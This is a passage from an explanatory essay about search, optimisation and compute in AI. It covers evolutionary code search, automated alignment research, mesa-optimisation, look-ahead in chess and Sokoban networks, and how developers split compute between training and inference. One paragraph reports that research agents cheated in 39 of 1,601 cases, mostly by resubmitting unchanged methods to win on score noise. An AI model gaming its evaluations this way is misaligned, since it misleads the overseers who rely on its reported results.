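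Random mutations usually break a program. A language model's changes are less likely to, because it has been trained on a great deal of working code. According to DeepMind, AlphaEvolve needed thousands of proposals, while its predecessor FunSearch needed millions. With fewer proposals to test, AlphaEvolve could use evaluations that take hours. It also tests programs on easy cases first and drops the failures, which saves compute in the same way as Hyperband.

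AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's method from 1969 needs. DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve sped up part of the code used to train Gemini and shortened the whole training run by 1%, which is a large saving because the run is so expensive.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) points out that if every evaluation has the same time limit, total processor time is proportional to the number of calls to the language model. With a ten-minute limit, 5,000 proposals take up to 833 processor-hours, or about eight hours on 100 processors. The paper's mathematicians often asked for programs that themselves search for a solution, so one expensive call to the model could direct ten minutes of cheap search.

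Precise scoring makes even tiny improvements usable. One test problem is to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached 2.93794. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, beat this with three different commercial models, and also with a small open model, which reached 2.93957 after 50 extra rounds. That is an improvement of only 0.06%, which would be noise in most experiments with trained models, but here a computer can confirm it by checking that no circles overlap.

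### Automated research

Researchers have since used the same kind of loop on experiments that involve training a model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for better ways to train a strong model with labels from a weak one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two human researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The copies reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

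The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, neither of which the copies had worked on, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. This was a single trial, but it suggests that part of the gain depended on the particular small models in the experiment.

In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model on several benchmarks.

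The agents proposed 1,601 methods over all the runs. At half an hour each, training them all would take about 800 GPU-hours, or 33 GPU-days, not counting evaluation or running the agents. Zoph and Le's search used 22,400 GPU-days for 12,800 designs, so each of its trials used about 80 times as much GPU time.

For all ten kinds of behaviour, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison is biased in the agents' favour because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good, noise in the scores would put the best about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

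Some agents exploited this noise by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and 26 of those were of this kind. Agents that optimised for only one benchmark found methods that didn't generalise, so the team scored each method on three to five benchmarks and gave it zero if it failed to improve any one of them.

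Claude Sonnet 5 also did this work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set raised the model's safety score in simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for this same score, and the test covered only the ten behaviours in the study.

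The longer each attempt takes, the fewer can be made. With five GPUs, 150 half-hour training runs take 15 hours. If a failure appeared only after the trained model had worked for two days, testing 150 methods on the same GPUs would take at least 60 days. Chen and colleagues expect this to slow progress on such failures, and suggest training a model to predict which experiments are worth running. That would replace the evaluation with a proxy that takes less time and compute, but the proxy's mistakes would carry over into the loop.

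More compute doesn't help if the evaluation is unreliable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research is hard to supervise, and that the results can look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Searching harder can then make the outcome worse, as in Halder and Pehlevan's model of an inaccurate judge.

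## Whether trained networks learn to search

In all these loops, people wrote the outer search and could count the candidates it tried. A trained network might also search internally, even though nobody programmed it to. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a trained model that itself optimises when it runs a *mesa-optimiser*, and the training algorithm that produced it the *base optimiser*. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because a mesa-optimiser could pursue an objective that differs from the one used in training. The question also matters for compute, because a network that searches whenever it runs still does some of the search at the moment of decision, after training has finished.

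### Why training might produce a search

The main argument for expecting mesa-optimisation is that a search can be a compressed form of a complicated policy. A route through a maze with 10,000 two-way junctions takes 10,000 bits to write down, while a program that can solve any maze fits in a few lines of code. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to favour simple solutions, so it might produce the general program even if the training data contained only one maze.

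Varied environments strengthen the argument. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model in which an environment has N kinds of situation and each needs its own policy. Training supplies P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. It uses f(x) of these bits to build a model that can supply x bits of its own in any situation, and divides the rest between the N situations. The best x is then

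$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right].$$

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 10,000 and f(x) = x<sup>2</sup>.

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation from training | Bits per situation from the model's own optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

Training does nearly all the optimisation when a network has to handle only a few situations, but when there are many, it cannot optimise the network's response to each one enough, and producing a network that is itself an optimiser works better.

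The formula leaves out the compute needed to run that optimiser. A blind search needs about 2<sup>x</sup> attempts to supply x bits, so the 50 bits in the middle row would take about 10<sup>15</sup> attempts. Hubinger and colleagues do note that limited compute caps x.

They also give reasons why training might not produce a search. Developers use vastly more compute to train a model than to run it once, so it usually makes sense to do most of the optimising during training and produce a network of finely tuned heuristics. A penalty on running time would favour heuristics further. A search algorithm may also be hard to reach through training, because gradient descent improves a network in small steps and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance.

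Hubinger and colleagues thought games such as chess might be an exception, because the best programs of the time relied on a hand-written tree search. They wrote that if an ordinary network could learn to play chess well without one, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

### A fixed budget of layers

The compression argument is based on a program's length, not its running time. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, objects that a preference for short programs describes human programmers better than gradient descent. Programmers like short programs because their own time is worth more than the computer's. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is fixed. In Vendrov's example, that computation has 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

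That is five billion multiply-adds in total. If evaluating one candidate took 50 million, the network could evaluate a hundred candidates, using its entire budget. A standard transformer performs the same number of operations per token whether it searches or not, so training can't make it faster by removing a search, but doing so would free layers to run a better heuristic.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, adds that a network without recurrence can't run the same layer twice, so it would need a fresh copy of the search step in every layer, which wastes parameters. The essay compares such a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time for a proper tree search but has instincts that come from years of longer calculations. On this view, researchers should expect a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like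 parts.

One reader of that essay cited experiments in which a 12-layer transformer learned a new function from examples in its prompt. The transformer's predictions were about as accurate as those of a small network trained on the same examples with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Twelve layers can't carry out 5,000 steps in sequence, so if the transformer was optimising, it must have used a method with far fewer steps.

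Vendrov also doubts that gradient descent favours short programs. A reader argued that simple behaviours correspond to more parameter settings, so training is more likely to find one. Vendrov answered that gradient descent seems to prefer functions with a small norm, a measure of size, and that these may take just as long to describe. They did not settle the question, and the compression argument depends on gradient descent favouring short programs.

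He allows that a network may have no better option than to search in some cases, such as a randomly generated maze, which has few regularities for a heuristic to use. His argument also doesn't cover control, in which a system such as a thermostat keeps adjusting towards a target without comparing alternatives.

### Two meanings of "search"

John Wentworth replied within days in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). He argued that critics were picturing a process that proposes complete plans and discards the bad ones, and that people seldom plan this way. Someone who needs groceries first finds a free hour in the calendar, then picks a shop near where they will be, and leaves the exact route until later. Each step rules out a huge number of plans without examining any of them.

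Such shortcuts can be reusable. Ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which can guide a search such as A\*. Dropping constraints also produces heuristics for many other problems, and a heuristic that suits an environment usually works for many goals within it. A planner can also call itself on subproblems, for example to get from Los Angeles to San Francisco on the way to Seattle. Wentworth therefore expects training to favour a single compact routine that accepts any goal, rather than many separate routines.

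Breaking a problem into independent parts lets a planner achieve much more with a small budget. With 20 evaluations, a planner can find the best of 20 complete plans. If the plan consists of ten independent choices with two options each, the planner can find the best of all 1,024 plans with the same 20 evaluations by evaluating each option separately.

Part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. In the comments under his essay, Vendrov uses the word for a process that evaluates many candidates before returning one. Wentworth uses it for any process that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. Both count A\* and gradient descent as search, but they disagree about Gauss–Jordan elimination, a method for solving systems of linear equations. Vendrov finds it odd to call this a search because it never evaluates a candidate. They also differ on whether human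 problem-solving counts, since a person working on a hard problem may consider only a few dozen possibilities. *Searching for Search* (2022) concludes that researchers don't really know what the word covers beyond the standard examples.

Either definition leaves open how many alternatives a trained network compares when it runs, and whether it has a general routine that would work equally well for a new goal. Most experiments so far address only the first question.

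### Look-ahead in a chess network

Vendrov was unsure whether AlphaZero's policy network was searching, but expected that it wasn't. This network proposes moves without the tree search around it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the same kind of network in Leela Chess Zero. Leela's network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it chooses a move in a single pass.

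The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles that each have one winning move. They removed those that Leela got wrong and those that a weaker network could solve, since simple heuristics were probably enough for the latter. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In each, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. If Leela looks ahead, information about the player's second move should affect its choice of the first.

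To test this, the team used *activation patching*. They altered a position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that the right move was no longer good. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. Doing this in the tenth layer for the square where the player's second move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, would cut it only to about 37%.

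One of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention connections seems to carry this information back from the square of the second move to the square of the first. When Jenner and colleagues set that connection to zero, it did at least as much damage as a fall from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 connections in the same part of the layer did much less damage.

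The team also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, to predict the player's second move. The probe was right 92% of the time, while a probe on an untrained copy of Leela correctly predicted the move's landing square 15% of the time.

Together, the three results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in hard positions. But they concern one line of play at a time, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves. Leela gave each move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the *later* move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line, as we would expect if it weighs the consequences of both.

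Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead, up to the player's fourth, though the probe could barely detect the fourth. He couldn't rule out that all these findings reflect sophisticated pattern matching. Either way, choosing between two lines supplies at most one bit, while the search programs that use Leela's network to play examine hundreds or thousands of positions per move.

Finding a move by looking ahead doesn't guarantee that the network will play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann and colleagues applied Leela's final output step to each earlier layer to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. After 12 of the 15 layers, it played at a rating of 1,117, and the last three layers raised this to 2,268. But in 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right answer and the final output did not. Patching and probes gave much the same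 results on these puzzles as on solved ones, so the look-ahead was still working.

Most of the lost solutions were sacrifices, and Leela usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves. When they changed the activations so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

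They also ran the search that produces Leela's training data on the lost puzzles. On average, 93% of its visits went to the right move, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. A preference that helps in ordinary games had outweighed the look-ahead in unusual ones. This is close to the mixture of heuristics and search-like parts that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted, although the look-ahead is more orderly than the essay suggests.

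### Planning in Sokoban

Leela learned by imitating the results of a search, so its training may have favoured look-ahead unusually strongly. Agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, learn only from rewards. Pushing a box against a wall can make the level impossible, so planning helps. The standard test network has three layers and runs them three times per move. It is recurrent, meaning it carries its activations over to the next move, and it has no built-in model of the game.

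Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict from an agent's activations which way it would next push a box off each square. The predicted pushes formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The agent sometimes dropped a blocked route for a longer one.

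To test whether the agent uses these routes, the team built levels with a short way and a long way to the solution. They added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent plan the long way. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of attempts to redirect the agent and 80.6% of attempts to redirect a box. With random directions of the same size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

Planning from both ends suits a network with few layers. If each update extends the route by one square at each end, connecting a box to a target 20 squares away takes ten updates instead of 20. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later traced part of the mechanism in the weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Certain channels store the direction in which a box will move from each square. Learned filters extend these plans from both ends, and negative values mark obstacles.

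More time improves the plans. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves at the start, its planned routes came closer to those it eventually took. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. The agent had also learned to gain time for itself by sometimes walking in circles before making a push it couldn't undo, and its plan changed 60% faster while it circled. Every step slightly reduces the agent's reward, so it had in effect learned that extra computation is sometimes worth a small loss of reward.

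The two groups nevertheless describe the agent differently. Bush and colleagues see a strong resemblance to a parallel search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the best. They found a plan that predicts box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but they could not find a stored value for each competing plan. Waiting also didn't help most on the levels where A\* had to examine the most positions. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search.

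As with Vendrov and Wentworth, much of this disagreement is about what "search" means. Both groups found a network that builds a plan, acts on it and improves it with more computation. Repairing one plan is optimisation, but it doesn't require comparing many candidates. It also takes much less computation than comparing them, which may be why training produced it.

### Graphs and rhymes

In 2024, Abulhair Saparov and colleagues tested whether small transformers can learn to search a graph. The network received a list of one-way links and had to find the next step on a path from a start to a goal. It learned to do this when the training examples were carefully chosen. It computed the set of points reachable from each point, working on all points in parallel, and each layer combined the sets from the previous layer. The search distance can therefore double with every layer, so ten layers could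 in principle follow a path of about a thousand links.

This weakens the argument that a network with n layers can perform only n steps of a search. But the transformers had more difficulty learning the task on larger graphs, and adding parameters didn't help. Gradient descent failed to find a suitable algorithm even though one existed. That fits Hubinger and colleagues' point about reachability better than Vendrov's point about the budget. These were small models trained on a single artificial task, so the failure may not carry over to large language models.

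Anthropic reported a small case of planning in a large language model in 2025. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", researchers found internal representations of "rabbit" and "habit" before it started the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that led up to that word.

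The model had therefore picked the line's last word first and written the rest to lead up to it. The researchers saw only a couple of candidates for that word, though, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A planned rhyme is a good example of the planning Wentworth describes, because fixing the last word rules out most possible lines without examining them.

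### Written reasoning removes the fixed limit

Vendrov's argument applies to a single pass through a network. A chain of thought adds another pass for every token, so the number of serial steps is no longer fixed. The text also serves as memory, and the same layers run in every pass, so the model no longer needs a separate copy of the search step in each layer. Hubinger and colleagues had already written, in general terms, that a system that can save intermediate results has more time to finish its computation, and that this favours mesa-optimisation.

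Search can be hard to learn even when a model writes out its reasoning. Saparov and colleagues let their transformers write out the steps, but the models still had trouble with larger graphs. Mirtaheri and colleagues' small model, however, learned to explore a network of paths and backtrack from dead ends in a single long chain of thought.

Training on outcomes can now reward a search directly. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites the view that a reasoning model guides a search through possible chains of thought. Reinforcement learning makes the successful chains more likely, much as expert iteration trains a network on the moves its search selected. If trying something, checking it and starting again leads to more right answers, training will make the model do it more often.

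The same training can also shorten the search. Developers often reward brief answers. AdaptThink, for example, gives a bonus for answering directly. Such rewards act as a time penalty, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour heuristics. A model trained this way should stop searching on problems it has learned to answer at once and keep searching on the rest.

Even a long chain of thought compares few complete solutions. If each attempt takes 500 tokens, 10,000 tokens are enough for 20. Suppose the quality of the attempts follows a normal distribution and the model always selects the best one. The best of 20 is then about 1.9 standard deviations above the average attempt, while the best of a million would be about 4.9 above. The quality of the final answer must therefore come mostly from the quality of a typical attempt, which depends on training, unless the model can divide the problem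 into parts and solve them separately.

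## Where AI developers spend their compute

Training a model to reason well and letting it reason at length both need chips, so a developer has to divide a limited supply among four main uses: *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text; reinforcement learning on reasoning; experiments that help the developer decide how to do both kinds of training; and serving users. Developers publish little about this division, and the available figures don't all cover the same things.

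### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, using press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors that September. The reports put training compute at $3 billion and inference compute at $1.8 billion. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, as one year's share of a bill spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research bill $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of research and development.

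Epoch AI then estimated the cost of each released model's final training run. The largest was GPT-4.5's, for which it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. It estimated that all the final runs together cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

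Reinforcement learning was a tiny part of this. For the o-series, OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the models they were built on. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip prices and efficiency, the middle of that range would cost less than $10 million, but the true figure could easily be ten times as much.

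| Use of compute, OpenAI in 2024 | Rough amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, mostly pretraining | $470 million | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning for the o-series | under $10 million | 0.1% |
| Experiments and other R&D | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The documents included projections for the last quarter of the year, so none of these amounts is exact. The amounts also exclude what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

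OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other R&D for every dollar it spent on final training runs. The other R&D included trial runs, generating artificial training data, and training models it never released. In terms of nested optimisation, the final run is one inner loop, and most of the money goes to the search that precedes it.

Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which had disclosed their spending on R&D compute before selling shares in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, though the costs of the runs are again estimates. Without one family of video models, MiniMax's figure falls to about 12%.

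A company behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy methods that already work. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of the spending measured here, because they leave chips idle more often than a final run does.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

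OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, even though GPT-5's final training used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Spending on inference (serving users) grew faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. This is close to the even split between training and inference that the allocation rule predicts, but only if experiments count as training.

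The best source for 2026 is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed in October for its initial public offering. According to the filing, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that free access cost at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

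| Developer and period | R&D and internal use | Serving users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% | press reports and Epoch AI's assumptions |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 49% | company filing and Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34% | company filing and Tom's Hardware's estimate |

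The share for serving users rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, so the table doesn't support the common claim that inference is taking over developers' budgets. Anthropic's share might have been higher with more chips, because the company reported that customers wanted more compute than it had. Its spending has since risen quickly, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

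These categories classify compute by its purpose, and much of the R&D compute goes to running models. Reinforcement learning and producing artificial training data both require a model to write large amounts of text, as does research with AI agents, including the automated research loops described earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. None of this counts as serving users, although the chips do the same kind of work in both cases.

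The research firm Gartner forecasts that in 2026 spending on inference will exceed spending on training for the first time, at $23.3 billion against $19 billion, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka. The forecast covers only cloud infrastructure designed for AI that customers rent on demand. Its worldwide total of $42 billion is less than the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI alone has committed to spend on compute this year, so it must leave out much of the compute that large developers use. The 55% share for inference therefore can't be applied to a company such as Anthropic.

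### Why reinforcement learning returns so little per token

During pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, because the computer can compare each prediction with the next token in a real text. In reinforcement learning on reasoning, the model has to write a whole attempt before a checker marks it right or wrong.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical set-up. For each update, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems, 768 in total. Each attempt can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution. The model can therefore generate up to about 11 million tokens per update, for which training receives 768 scores, one per attempt. Pretraining on the same number of tokens would give feedback on about 11 million predictions.

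Even a single mark often carries little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information in its mark is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is one bit if half of the attempts succeed, but only 0.08 bits if one in a hundred does. GRPO and similar methods also judge each attempt against the others on the same problem, so they learn nothing when all 16 receive the same mark. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, this happens in 85% of groups. At 90% it happens in 19% of groups, and at 50% almost never. Khatri and colleagues therefore left such groups out of the update, and permanently dropped problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time.

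Writing the attempts is also inefficient. By the 2N and 6N rules, writing a token and then training on it takes about 8N operations, only a third more than pretraining on one. But the model has to write tokens one at a time, which chips do at a small fraction of their peak speed. Denain and Wu assumed that pretraining reaches 15–35% of peak speed and reinforcement learning 5–20%, or 1–10% in their appendix. Based on the middle of each range, an operation in reinforcement learning takes between two and seven times as much chip time as one in pretraining.

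Time spent waiting adds to the compute needed. Some chips generate attempts while others update the parameters, and usually the updating chips must wait for a finished batch of attempts. Khatri and colleagues compared this arrangement with a pipeline in which the generating chips never stop. They receive new parameters after every update, even halfway through an attempt, and the updating chips pause only if they get eight updates ahead. Both arrangements reached about the same final performance, but the pipeline needed less compute because fewer chips were idle.

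In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The high end applies to long tasks. If an attempt takes more than a million tokens and the only feedback is whether it succeeded, the model gets less than one bit of information per million tokens.

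The estimate is a sound limit on the amount of information, but it doesn't measure how useful that information is. Many of the bits in pretraining describe names, dates and phrasing, while a mark for a correct proof rewards a way of reasoning. Some improvements also need very few bits. In Gan and Isola's example, the model needed only 13 parameters, which hold 416 bits at 32 bits each. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason with 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Ord's argument is stronger for tasks that take days, where one attempt uses a lot of compute and still ends in a single mark.

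### How performance grows with reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether developers can predict the results of reinforcement learning, as they can for pretraining. They fitted an S-shaped curve,

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where R is the share of test problems that the model solves after training with compute C. It starts at R<sub>0</sub> and approaches a ceiling A. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

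With B = 2, which is close to the fit for their best method, the model has made 20% of the possible gain at half C<sub>mid</sub>, 80% at twice C<sub>mid</sub> and 94% at four times C<sub>mid</sub>. Training beyond that adds very little unless the developer changes something that raises the ceiling.

Most of the design choices tested affected how fast a model approached its performance ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. More precise arithmetic in the last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. With the other improvements in place, the same change hardly mattered for the smaller model tested, though it still helped the larger one. Longer attempts and larger batches slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, so short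 runs can make the worse method look better.

The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so better pretraining can greatly reduce how much reinforcement learning is needed. All these curves measure performance on held-out problems, mostly in mathematics, from the same collection as the training problems, so they are weaker evidence of performance on unfamiliar tasks.

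Predicting the rest of a run from its first half is a modest achievement compared with OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's pretraining error from far smaller models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit them in mathematics, and less reliable for coding and planning. An S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute both fitted its data very well. An S-shaped curve is almost straight near its middle on a logarithmic scale, so most runs end before the two forecasts diverge, and developers often can't tell whether a ceiling is near until training reaches it.

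In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord concluded that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute, which lets a model reason for longer, typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. The estimate comes mainly from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a school mathematics contest, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so the same gain takes about four tenfold increases instead of two.

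Ord added that developers could make large increases in reinforcement learning compute only because they started from so little. From DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 3.75% of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase brings reinforcement learning to 37.5%, which is easily manageable, but a second brings it to 3.75 times the pretraining compute, which would be most of the compute used in training. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI already increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

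Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the graphs have few points and no numbers on their compute axes. It also points out that a better training method can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the best method's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. If OpenAI's slope doubled, reinforcement learning would need 100 times as much compute for the same gain, instead of 10,000 times. The figure of 10,000 is therefore best treated as specific to OpenAI's early reasoning models, since a different training method could change it a great deal.

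### Who pays for long reasoning

Unlike training, long reasoning costs the developer money with every query, and hard problems can be expensive. Epoch AI set a budget of $300 or 72 hours per problem in its FrontierMath runs on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. About 1.6 million problems at $300 each would cost as much as all of OpenAI's final training runs for 2024.

Ord expects costs of this kind to slow progress. He thinks reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to use longer chains of thought, so users benefit only if someone pays for the extra tokens. Once further increases in reinforcement learning become impractical, most gains will have to come from reasoning that is orders of magnitude longer, which will raise deployment costs.

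Epoch AI agrees that more inference is often a more efficient way to solve a task than more reinforcement learning, if the model can solve the task at all. It also agrees that the new tasks reinforcement learning makes possible tend to need long outputs. It mainly disagrees about how long the burden lasts, because the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls very fast as developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, models learn to reason more briefly, and chips and software improve.

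Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of five to ten a year. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total price fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold at an annual rate. At Epoch AI's estimated rates, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 to $2,000 in two years.

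Other measurements also show prices falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) assembled what they describe as the largest dataset so far of the prices of running benchmarks, and found that the price of a given score had fallen remarkably fast in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. A more recent Epoch AI report, described in Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, found that the price of answering one question from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was falling by a factor of 13 a year. That figure is for models that score at least 81.25% on the test.

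A factor of 13 on one multiple-choice test shouldn't be applied to all the work models do. Epoch AI warned in February that small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. There may also be a size below which a model can't handle general tasks, however well a developer trains it, in which case the price decline would slow.

These prices also don't directly address Ord's concern, which is about the newest abilities. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has come from using more expensive models. Suppose a new ability requires 30 times as much reasoning as the last one. With prices falling by a factor of five to ten a year, a query would take 18 to 25 months to return to the old price. By then, users may want something harder, so those who always want the best model can keep paying the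 higher price indefinitely, even though the price of any particular task falls.

A third position is that inference costs are rising mostly because models are taking on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for the increase. A model may use more compute on the same task, or it may take on a task that would also have taken a person longer. If a developer pays ten times as much for a model to do ten times as much work, the cost per unit of work is unchanged.

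In another essay, Redwood Research compares the cost of models and people on tasks of a length that models complete half the time. The model costs roughly 3% as much as the person, and this share hasn't risen as models have improved. If someone could recognise failures at no cost and retry until the model succeeded, each task would take two attempts on average, or about 6% of the human cost. Checking long pieces of work is often expensive, so the real saving is smaller. Still, the gap is wide enough that the price of inference is unlikely to be what stops people from using models for these tasks at present.

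The evidence therefore supports the view of Epoch AI and Redwood Research that most tasks will become affordable. Ord's argument is stronger for frontier progress, where each new gain needs more tokens before prices have had time to fall.

### How much inference the chips can supply

Prices can also rise if demand grows faster than the supply of chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that a shortage was likely soon, especially for AI agents that work with long contexts. It expected the best models to become more expensive to use and ordinary users to move to smaller ones, which improve quickly enough that these users might still be able to do everything they could before.

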